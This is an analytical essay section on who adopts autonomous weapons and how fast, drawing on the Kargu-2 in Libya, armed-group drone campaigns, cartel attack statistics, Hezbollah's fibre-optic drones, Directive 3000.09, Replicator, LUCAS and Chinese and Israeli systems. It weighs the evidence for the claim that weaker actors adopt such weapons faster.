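Specialists disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's account. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints much of Vincent's article. In that article, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn says the account "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agrees that the Kargu-2 could work that way but sees no proof that it did. He also notes that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in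 the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. Connecticut Public (2021) reports that Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted whether the weapon had caused any casualties.

Better witnesses might not have settled whether the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously because, according to Kallenborn, it looks exactly the same in autonomous mode as when a person is flying it. Investigators would need the drone's software settings or the operator's records.

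The Panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side. It identified the Harpy on 6 April, before it identified the Kargu-2, but didn't name the country responsible. Hardly anyone noticed this entry, although there is much less doubt about the Harpy's ability to choose its own target than about the Kargu-2's. Unlike the Kargu-2, however, which can attack people, the Harpy attacks radars.

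### The maker's reply

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks on its own. According to the EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. He said the autonomous functions were for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the Panel's account. According to the Turkish site TurDef, he said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

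Bode and Watts found that, before the Panel's findings came out, STM promoted the Kargu-2's "autonomous and manual modes" and its deep-learning algorithms. The brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems* instead describes the operator as carrying out the whole strike. STM may have exaggerated earlier and then corrected itself, or it may have described a real function and then stopped mentioning it.

The company has since become more open about autonomy. In May 2026, STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus under a single operator had attacked targets with live ammunition in a Turkish military exercise, and Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM claims that the swarm can tell soldiers from vehicles and engage them accordingly. The announcement suggests that the company has relaxed, at least in exercises, the principle Güleryüz defended in 2021 that a person should always be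 involved. It doesn't show what a Kargu-2 did in 2020, because drone software changes a lot in six years.

### Who paid and who decided

The Tripoli government was clearly the weaker side in 2019, which is probably why it turned to Turkey. But Turkey's army is among the largest in NATO, and Turkey chose which weapons to send. It had adopted the Kargu in 2018, before Haftar attacked Tripoli. STM's first export contract was for delivery in 2021, so the Kargu-2s in Libya probably came from Turkey's own stocks. Turkish personnel may also have operated them. Demir's defence, which is about how Turkish forces give orders, would make little sense if Libyans had been operating them.

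Turkey also sent the frigates, missiles and howitzers that turned the war around, many of them before the Panel identified a Kargu-2. The side Turkey supplied was chasing a retreating enemy, so it wasn't desperate. Nasu's legal concern that the Kargu-2's software might not recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier applies mainly to an army that is winning.

Libya may have paid for Turkey's help. The Panel found letters from 2019 in which Libya's interior ministry sought to transfer about €70 million, €170 million and €169 million to a Turkish arms group. The last two may be the same request made twice, which would bring the total to about €240 million. The Panel was almost certain that the money was for weapons. Libya has oil, and a poorer government in the same danger might have had less to offer.

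Armenia also had a patron, Russia, which was stronger than Turkey. Russia supplied it with discounted tanks, missiles and jets, but very little onboard autonomy. What a weak country gets from a patron depends on what the patron makes and is willing to supply, and on the patron's relations with other countries. Russia was selling weapons to Azerbaijan at the same time.

STM reports that it has exported the Kargu to 15 countries, so a government that wants one no longer needs Turkey to join its war, though it still needs the money and Turkey's approval.

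## Armed groups: many drones, little proven autonomy

The Libyan government that Turkey rescued had an army, oil and international recognition. Most armed groups have much less, so the desperation hypothesis should apply most strongly to them.

The claim that weaker actors adopt faster fits armed groups' use of drones fairly well. In 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran backs, launched three explosive-carrying drones at Israel, and Israeli jets shot down all three. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists this as the earliest recorded attack of its kind by an armed group. Only three countries had armed drones at the time, by the count of Horowitz and his colleagues, so Hezbollah was trying them out before nearly every government. The comparison is a little unfair, because that count mostly covers large drones that return to base, and Hezbollah had Iranian help.

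The hypothesis fits armed groups' use of autonomy badly. As of late 2026, there is no well-documented case of an armed group using a weapon that chose its own target. Nearly all the drones they are known to have used had a remote pilot or flew to a position set before launch.

### Which groups use drones most

Håvard Haugstvedt, a researcher at the University of Stavanger, found 1,122 armed-drone attacks by armed groups between 2006 and 2023. The Houthis carried out 431 of them and Islamic State 257, together 61 per cent of the total. Both groups ruled territory, collected money and ran workshops. Many other groups appear in the data only once or twice. All of these groups were weaker than the states they fought, but those that used drones most were among the strongest and best organised of the armed groups.

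Islamic State had both a need for drones and the capacity to use them. Its leaders knew they couldn't match the American-led coalition's money, and drones gave them a cheap way to fight back, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The group began using drones for reconnaissance in 2014, then modified commercial models to drop small bombs while a pilot watched through the camera. A central committee ran the programme and standardised the munitions.

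Islamic State's drone attacks peaked in 2017, when it was defending Mosul and Raqqa. It lost both cities that year and has been far weaker since, yet Haugstvedt's total for the group hardly changed between his 2020 study and the 2024 update. If weakness drove adoption, the group should have relied on drones more after its defeat. Instead, it seems to have lost the workshops, buyers and safe ground for experiments that had made its drone programme possible.

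Hamas carefully prepared a smaller campaign. On 7 October 2023 it used cheap commercial drones to knock out cameras and observation towers along the Gaza border while rockets and infantry attacked. Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, who study how armed groups use drones, titled their article on the attack *How Hamas Innovated with Drones to Operate like an Army*. Hamas also launched 35 of its own one-way Zouari attack drones, but no public evidence shows that they could recognise a target.

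Among armed groups, the Houthis have the longest-range drones. By 2018 they had the Samad-3, which United Nations investigators thought could fly 1,500 kilometres. In January 2019 their drones killed several Yemeni government officials. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The use of drones by nonstate actors* (2019) describes this as the first successful precision attack of its kind by an armed group. The Houthis also have versions of Iran's Shahed, which flies to stored coordinates.

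A moving ship is harder to hit than a fixed target because it doesn't stay at the coordinates given to the drone. To hit one, the Houthis need an operator who can correct the drone's course, a sensor that homes in on the ship, or luck. If an armed group has used autonomous target selection without anyone noticing, it is more likely to have happened in the Red Sea than in most other places.

Haugstvedt recorded 27 attacks in Myanmar, mostly by the People's Defence Force, which is fighting the military government that took power in 2021. The true number is probably higher, because he included only attacks whose details he could verify. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* mentions that rebels there allegedly brought down a transport helicopter with an FPV drone. In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has used drones for reconnaissance and planning. These are piloted drones too, and neither movement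 is known to have anything more advanced.

Armed groups have seldom needed one person to run many drones at once, which may be why autonomy has not been urgent. In Haugstvedt's data, they used a single drone in 79 per cent of recorded attacks. The true share is somewhat lower, because he assumed one drone unless a report mentioned more. The Houthis launched the two largest attacks, with 17 and 14 drones, and the defenders reportedly shot down every one.

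### The cartels' attacks

Mexican authorities seized one of the country's first armed drones at a traffic stop in October 2017. According to army figures that CSIS cites, drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues use the same figures as an example of how fast a capability can spread. Later counts are hard to reconcile with these figures.

| Who counted | Area | Period | Attacks |
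|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican army | Mexico | 2020 | 5 |
| Mexican army | Mexico | 2021 | 107 |
| Mexican army | Mexico | 2022 | 233 |
| Mexican army | Mexico | First half of 2023 | 260 |
| Haugstvedt | Mexico | 2006–2023 | 22 |
| A late-2025 study | Mexico | 2023 | 35 |
| The same study | Mexico | 2024 | 77 |
| ACLED | Latin America | 2018 to August 2026 | About 670 |
| Several sources combined | Mexico | 2020–2026 | More than 1,000 |

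The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a study that the Latin Times reported. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, published its count in a report that Amaya describes in *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*. The combined total is from Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026), which draws on army records, ACLED and private consultancies.

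The army's figures add up to 605 attacks by mid-2023. At the pace of early 2023, Mexico would have had nearly 1,700 more by September 2026. A total of just over 1,000 would mean only about 400 more, a steep fall in the rate of attacks. That would be consistent with Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones*, which reports that Mexico's defence secretary has said drone attacks are declining but gave no figures or dates.

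ACLED's data suggest the opposite. More than 72 per cent of its events date from after the start of 2025, leaving fewer than 190 in all of Latin America before then. The Mexican army counted more than that in Mexico in 2022 alone. Much of ACLED's increase also comes from Colombia, which has 97 of the 182 municipalities where it recorded armed drones. There is good evidence that attacks in Mexico rose at first, though the size of that rise is less certain, and nobody can say with confidence whether they have gone up or down since 2023.

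Cartel drones are mostly ordinary quadcopters that hover over a target while the pilot releases an explosive. CSIS describes a video from April 2025 that appears to show a cartel's first use of an FPV drone, in a failed attack. The experts Amaya interviewed in 2026 agreed that there were no reports of organised crime in the region using one-way attack drones, though they may not have known of the video or may not have counted it. By either account, the cartels are well behind where Ukraine was in 2023.

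Cartels are not obviously weak actors in the relevant sense, either. Many of their attacks are on each other, and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, one of the most prolific drone users, is also among the most powerful cartels. It has a dedicated drone unit with its own insignia, which money and organisation explain better than desperation does.

Governments' use of drones can also overtake that of the groups they are fighting. Human Rights Watch, which Amaya cites, found that drone strikes by Haiti's security forces killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026. All the armed-group attacks in Haugstvedt's data killed 494 people over 18 years, though he had death counts for only about half of the attacks.

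### Hezbollah's answer to jamming

Hezbollah provides the best test of whether a desperate group will turn to autonomy. Its supply line through Syria was disrupted when the Assad government fell in December 2024. Since March 2026 it has again been at war with Israel, which has one of the world's most advanced militaries and jams Hezbollah's drones. If need were enough to make a group adopt autonomy, Hezbollah should have been among the first to use software for aiming.

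Hezbollah chose drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which pilots fly by live video, as DW explains. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that the group published its first video of an attack with one in late March. A military expert close to the group put the price at $300 to $400 per drone. Hezbollah apparently makes them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics, and Ynet mentions makeshift production sites in southern Lebanon and the Beqaa valley.

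Fibre-optic cable has worked well enough for Hezbollah. The group launched more than 80 explosive drones over several weeks in spring 2026, and about 15 hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian, according to the Alma Center's *Hezbollah’s FPV Explosive Drone Threat*. Less than a fifth of the drones hit, but at $350 each, they cost about $1,900 per hit. In August, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) described fibre-optic drones as the group's main weapon against Israeli forces.

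Hezbollah does not seem to be short of pilots. Senior Israeli officials told reporters that its drone unit in the south had 100 specialised operators and had launched 160 drones since early March, according to the Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026). If so, the average operator had launched fewer than two drones in about two months. A group in that position needs more or better drones before it needs software to replace its pilots.

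This could change if the attacks grow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against ‘Swarms of Hezbollah Drones’* (2026) reports that in November Israel was reinforcing its positions against possible attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones at once. It also describes a dispute over whether Israel was really alarmed or was preparing the ground for an offensive. According to ISW's *Hezbollah’s FPV Drones Pose an Acute Challenge to Israel*, the threat was limited for the time being. A hundred pilots could in principle fly a hundred drones together, but coordinating them would be difficult, and autonomy would start to help with that.

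### Why the evidence is thin

Warnings about armed groups using autonomous weapons long predate any evidence of use. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy discussed the danger eight years ago (GCSP, 2018). The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) went further, writing that armed groups could already convert civilian drones into autonomous weapons and that nobody could stop the software from spreading once it existed. He called on states to agree on measures against this. Russell was writing about what was possible, so the lack of a known case since then doesn't refute his warning.

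An armed group might also have used an autonomous weapon without anyone noticing. Nobody could establish whether the Kargu-2s in Libya were in autonomous mode, and The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes the same difficulty with Russian loitering munitions. Armed groups leave investigators even fewer records than governments do.

The word "swarm" adds to the confusion. Amaya quotes a report of coordinated "swarm" attacks by the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group. Engineers generally use the word for drones that coordinate with each other, but drones that several pilots launch at the same moment look much the same from the ground.

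On the other hand, armed groups like to advertise new weapons, and Hezbollah showed off its fibre-optic drones within weeks of returning to war. Israel examines the drones that come down on its side, and would probably publicise one that found and attacked people by itself. Neither has reported such a weapon, which is moderate evidence that Hezbollah, at least, hasn't used one. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about groups in places with few journalists and no well-equipped enemy.

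### What is within reach, and whether it is worth having

RUSI divides autonomous weapons into three classes, which help to separate what armed groups could get from what they would want. "Minimum viable product" weapons are homemade from commercial hardware and software. RUSI considers them within the reach of armed groups and the biggest proliferation risk, but fragile and individually no great threat to a modern military. "Military off the shelf" weapons are finished products that are spreading to anyone with enough money, including some armed groups. "Boutique" weapons are complex systems built for a particular target, such as part of an enemy's strategic defences, and for now only the wealthiest states can afford them.

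RUSI argues that a weapon must be within its user's reach and also offer an "adoption advantage" over what the user already has. It finds that advanced conventional weapons still have an advantage over homemade and off-the-shelf autonomous ones in many areas. Most armed groups don't have advanced conventional weapons, so for them the more relevant comparison is with a piloted drone. It is cheap and fairly accurate, and the pilot can recognise a target better than basic software can.

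Lack of skill is one of several practical limits that make homemade autonomy even less attractive. Kempkey and colleagues mention reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. If the reports are right, this training would make them better pilots but wouldn't help them build reliable recognition software. Pilots can also teach other pilots, but a small group may have nobody who can maintain the software.

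Testing is probably a bigger obstacle. A group in hiding can run far fewer tests than the armies in Ukraine, and each test may reveal the group's location. Islamic State could experiment because it controlled large areas where it met little opposition, and few groups have held such territory since.

CSIS notes that most armed groups have no manufacturing base and depend on commercial drones, and it recommends that governments target the supply chains. Hezbollah is a partial exception because it has its own workshops, but these also rely on civilian electronics.

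If piloted drones already meet these groups' needs, their interest in autonomy will probably depend on whether piloting keeps working. Mexico's defence secretary told reporters in 2026 that the military had deployed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border. The cartels have begun to buy jammers too, and CSIS describes a photograph of a member of one Sinaloa faction carrying one that sells for about $100,000. In Ukraine, heavy jamming pushed both armies toward onboard guidance, and the same could eventually happen in Mexico. But Hezbollah's experience suggests that an armed group facing jamming may try cable-guided drones first. Autonomy would become much more attractive if defenders found a cheap way to stop those as well.

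### Groups that can tolerate mistakes

The best argument for expecting autonomous attacks soon is that some groups don't need good software. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) lists three things that discourage the use of autonomous weapons: they aim imprecisely, an expensive one may fail, and hitting the wrong target has political and moral consequences. Brian Fishman, a former research director at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, thinks all three will usually restrain states more than terrorists. A group willing to attack civilians can accept crude recognition and a cheap weapon. Fishman considers autonomous attacks by terrorists inevitable and expects them within the next few years.

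Fishman discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Under the earlier decision rule, the actors he describes have a very low d, meaning they give little weight to the harm their errors cause. They would adopt autonomous weapons sooner than an army even if their software were worse.

Haugstvedt's data suggest that the argument applies to fewer groups than one might think. About half of the recorded attacks were on military targets, and nearly 58 per cent were on targets that are hard to attack. He concludes that armed groups choose their targets with some care and don't generally use drones to cause mass casualties. A group that wants to hit a particular army post needs about as much accuracy as an army does. Fishman himself doubts that simple software is ready for a battlefield like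 Ukraine's, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures.

But it would take only one group to prove Fishman right, and past behaviour may be a poor guide. He recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, yet three years later it and its associates were adopting it in earnest. Armed groups' use of drones has also had long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts, such as the surge in Islamic State's attacks. The absence of autonomous attacks up to 2026 is therefore good evidence that weakness alone hasn't produced them, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in 2029.

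### Adopters with a sponsor

Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 per cent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data, or about 600. These ties make it hard to say whether the adopter was the group or Iran. Iran supplied the Houthis with designs, parts and training, without which they would probably still be flying short-range drones. Counting the Houthis simply as a weak actor that adopted early attributes the work of Iranian engineers to the Houthis' weakness. Iran is itself much weaker than the United States, so a supporter of the desperation hypothesis could argue that Iran's weakness explains the programme. That may be true, but it would be evidence about a state with an arms industry rather than about armed groups.

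Hezbollah's FPV drones are a better example of a group adopting a weapon on its own. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Stracquadanio that Hezbollah was teaching itself to use them. But he also thought Russian forces had probably trained Iranians on some small drones, and some of that expertise may have reached Lebanon.

A sponsor can itself be the weaker side in a war. In late 2024, reports emerged that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group that was also the weaker side in its war against Assad, an ally of Russia. The group overthrew him soon afterwards.

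None of these transfers is known to have included a weapon that chooses its own targets, but few legal rules would prevent such a transfer. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* finds that the law of armed conflict doesn't explicitly require states to review a weapon they intend only to give away, or to train the people who receive it. It argues that states could still be persuaded to do both out of self-interest. A sponsor has some reason for caution, since it may get the blame for whatever the weapon hits.

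A transfer would also remove most of the limits on skill, testing and supply, because the sponsor would already have dealt with them. An armed group could then go from no autonomy to regular use within weeks. The timing would depend mainly on when the sponsor decided to hand over the weapons, and the group might have been just as desperate for years beforehand.

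## What the strongest militaries have fielded

The strongest militaries have the engineers, test ranges and money that armed groups lack, and more than forty years ago they fielded weapons that choose their own targets. The claim that they lag behind weaker actors is based mostly on cheap drones, which the United States in particular has been slow to field.

### Early autonomous weapons

A weaker country's use of missiles helped push the strongest navy toward autonomous weapons. In October 1967, four months after Israel had routed Egypt's army, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles. Larger navies saw that a small boat could now destroy a warship from many kilometres away. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that it began installing on ships in 1980. In automatic mode, Phalanx detects an incoming missile, assesses whether it is a threat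 and fires without a further human decision.

Phalanx was one of several such weapons. Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles, and Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Both have automatic modes that crews can turn on. CAPTOR was a mine anchored in deep water that listened for a submarine and then released a torpedo.

| Weapon | Country | In service from | Targets | Human role after activation |
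|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | United States | 1979 | Submarines | None |
| Phalanx | United States | 1980 | Missiles and aircraft close to a ship | Can stop it |
| Patriot | United States | Early 1980s | Aircraft, later also missiles | Can stop it in automatic mode |
| Aegis | United States | 1983 | Missiles and aircraft | Can stop it in automatic mode |
| Harpy | Israel | Early 1990s | Radars | None |

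Defensive weapons came first partly because people react too slowly to incoming fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. If a sailor needs three seconds to check the screen and press a button, the gun has two seconds left to hit it.

These targets are also easier to recognise than soldiers or trucks. Little else in the sky looks like a missile diving at a ship, and a radar's transmissions reveal it. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that they can't replace human judgment in close combat on land. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. His account shows how confusing ground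 combat is, although it describes a human error rather than a machine's.

Target recognition can fail even in the air. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen.

Most of these weapons defend ships and bases while a person watches, so a supporter of the desperation hypothesis could object that they are not what people fear from autonomous weapons. That objection doesn't apply to the Harpy, which nobody supervises after launch, or to the CAPTOR, which nobody supervised once it was armed. If only weapons that hunt people or vehicles on land count, there are too few confirmed adopters, weak or strong, to show that weak ones are faster.

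### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often claim it does. The Department of Defense sets the rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each target.

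Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target.

The directive has large exemptions. Drones with terminal guidance don't need the senior review, because an operator selects the target. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, such as Phalanx, don't need it either, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so a new CAPTOR wouldn't need the review. But an American version of the Harpy would need both approvals.

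The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Even with a waiver, the directive still requires realistic testing and a legal review. Recent laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

It is hard to tell how often the senior review has stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the directive came out, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. The Pentagon declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons with DefenseScoop (2023). As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself,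 but the Pentagon has not directly denied having one. Projects in development, such as an armed autonomous jet ski called Whiplash, could eventually qualify as such weapons.

The rules may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the review into law. The committee's draft would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. A drone cut off from its operator by jamming would have trouble meeting those conditions. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

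### The Pentagon's order to hurry

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the military to take more risks with AI. In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026), he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He tells officials to judge such trade-offs as if the country were at war.

The strategy ranges from office software to battle planning. The part closest to weapons is Swarm Forge, in which elite combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the board might be able to waive some of its requirements, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic,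 which refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, is another sign that the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions on its use of AI.

Hegseth is telling the Pentagon to put less weight on errors, which means a lower d in the earlier decision rule. Under the desperation hypothesis, a country close to defeat would do this. The United States wasn't close to defeat in January 2026, and its war with Iran had not yet begun. Hegseth's stated reason is a race with rivals, which he also says the United States is leading.

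### Replicator's missing thousands

The Pentagon had already tried to speed up adoption. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field cheap autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" by August 2025, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified.

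Replicator's supporters argue that its main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and officials told MeriTalk that thousands more systems were on contract. But the second phase, for defence against small drones, wasn't especially quick either. The Pentagon announced it in September 2024 and didn't announce its first purchase until January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

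Even if "hundreds" meant 900, Ukraine built that many drones every four hours in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because Replicator included larger and more complex systems, such as underwater drones. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying that year are a closer comparison, and they still outnumber Replicator's deliveries by more than ten to one. In both cases, "autonomous" usually did not mean that the drone chose its target.

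For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about twice the value of all the aerial drones that Ukrainian companies made in 2025. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain the difference. Much of the request was for large aircraft, ships and software, so the Pentagon was buying few small drones with it.

The Pentagon has reorganised the work twice since the deadline passed. It first moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command. Then, in September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to buy drones and field them across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Brandi Vincent, 2026) describes severe bottlenecks in the Pentagon's efforts to buy affordable drones.

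The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January, according to Brandi Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command also needs legislation from Congress. Ukraine had already made its drone forces a separate branch of its military in 2024. Hegseth called the American planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. The name suggests that American leaders see themselves as behind, even though they have the world's best-funded military.

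### An American copy of the Shahed

The American LUCAS drone is the clearest case of a strong military following a weaker one. DroneXL (2026) reports that SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, developed it from a captured Iranian Shahed. American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026).

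The American copy is smaller than the original. Defense News (2026) reports that it costs about $35,000 and that a related model, the FLM 136, can fly about 800 kilometres, less than half as far as a Shahed, and carry up to 18 kilograms. The American version reached combat about three and a half years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022. The US military moved quickly at the end, announcing its first LUCAS squadron and launching one of the drones from a ship in December 2025, less than three months before the drone's first attack.

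Published descriptions of LUCAS differ on how autonomous it is. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls it "largely autonomous", and DroneXL mentions AI flight controls and swarm coordination. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family, from which LUCAS comes, as relatively simple drones that fly pre-programmed paths.

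These descriptions could all be accurate. A drone that flies to stored coordinates without a pilot is "largely autonomous" in flight, but its crew has chosen the target. Swarm coordination might mean only that the drones avoid one another or arrive together. If a commander selected five launchers and the drones divided the launchers among themselves, the drones would probably still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person had selected that specific group. There is no good public evidence that LUCAS searches for targets nobody has selected.

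### China and Israel

China's most advanced autonomous weapons are known mainly from plans and displays. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Kyle Volpi Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found that the military was prototyping AI that could pilot unmanned combat vehicles and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". Procurement requests show what a military wants to develop, but not whether the prototypes worked or any unit received them.

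Television footage is even weaker evidence. China's state broadcaster showed armed robot dogs in combat drills in July 2025, and later a computer rendering of a mothership that would launch drones and missiles from orbit. The robot dogs are real hardware, but the footage can't establish whether a soldier was operating them by remote control.

The autonomous weapons China is known to have fielded are older ones. Its warships carry automatic guns much like Phalanx, and it bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s. China was therefore an early owner of autonomous weapons, at a time when it was much weaker than the United States. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it has fielded newer ones in large numbers. If it has, that would be evidence for capacity and against combat exposure as the explanation for adoption, because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

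Israel has a longer public record. Besides the Harpy, it has fielded Trophy, which detects a rocket flying at a tank and destroys it automatically. Trophy has protected Israeli tanks in combat since 2011. Like Phalanx, it defends against a threat that arrives too fast for a person to respond.

Evidence about newer Israeli weapons is less clear. In 2021 the Israeli military reportedly used a swarm of small drones to search for targets in Gaza, but public accounts don't establish that the drones attacked anything by themselves. Israeli companies advertise munitions that recognise targets automatically, but it's unclear whether the army uses them that way. Israel has also used software in Gaza to recommend people and buildings to attack. This raises serious questions about human approval, but the software isn't an autonomous weapon, because officers order the strikes and other weapons carry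 them out.

### What slows a strong military down

Procurement in general seems to have slowed the United States more than rules about autonomy have. As LUCAS shows, it was slow to field even cheap drones that don't choose their own targets. It has also been slow to buy weapons that shoot drones down, which raise few ethical objections. In November 2026 Hegseth was still trying to shorten the approval processes for those weapons, which Vincent (2026) describes as historically lengthy in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, likewise presents the new command as an answer to a buying system that can't keep pace with technology.

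Testing could become a bigger obstacle as weapons rely more on software. The directive requires the military to test software changes after a weapon's initial trials, to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Suppose the enemy changes its jamming every two weeks and each update takes six weeks to test. By the time an update reaches the troops, the enemy has changed its jamming three more times. To limit such delays, the directive calls for automated tests where feasible and for software that engineers can reprogram quickly. The Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, Liang reports. That might speed up fielding, but it would make errors harder to catch.

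There is much less evidence that legal and policy reviews cause delay. If no weapon had gone through the senior review before 2019, the review can't have delayed any before then. It may have discouraged companies and officers from proposing autonomous weapons at all, but that effect would leave few records.

There is clearer evidence that loyalty to crewed aircraft has slowed adoption. An experimental American combat drone landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but by 2016 the navy had decided to build a tanker instead, a choice Scharre attributes to protecting pilots' jobs. The 2018 contract aimed to have the tanker in service by 2024, and the navy later pushed that date back by at least two years. More than a decade after the landing, the navy still had no combat drone on its carriers. Not all of that delay comes from loyalty to pilots, because the tanker has also had ordinary manufacturing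 and testing problems.

Lack of urgency makes the other obstacles worse, because nobody hurries to remove them. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This suggests that the country is willing to wait. When it expected to need LUCAS drones soon, it went from announcing a squadron to using the drones in combat in under three months.

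A rich military can get around some of these obstacles by running several programmes at once, since it needs only one to succeed. Suppose each programme has a 30 per cent chance of fielding a useful weapon within five years. A poor army might be able to afford only one, which would probably fail. If a rich military runs five and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

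But American programmes aren't independent, because they share a Congress, a procurement system and many test ranges. If there were a 50 per cent chance that one of these would delay every programme for five years, no number of parallel programmes could raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. This is probably why the Pentagon keeps creating new organisations to get around its own rules. Parallel programmes help most when it is unclear which technology will work, and help little when procurement is the obstacle.

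### Slower only with cheap drones

Strong militaries have not been slower overall to adopt autonomous weapons. American and Israeli autonomous weapons were in service decades before the first reported Ukrainian attacks with such weapons. Most of the American and Israeli weapons countered a specific threat, such as a missile or a radar, that people or piloted aircraft handled badly. Both countries could also afford to develop them.

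The United States is years behind on cheap expendable drones, mainly in producing and buying them. The lag applies to piloted and pre-programmed drones as much as to smarter ones. Russia builds such drones in huge numbers, so military strength alone doesn't prevent a country from doing so.

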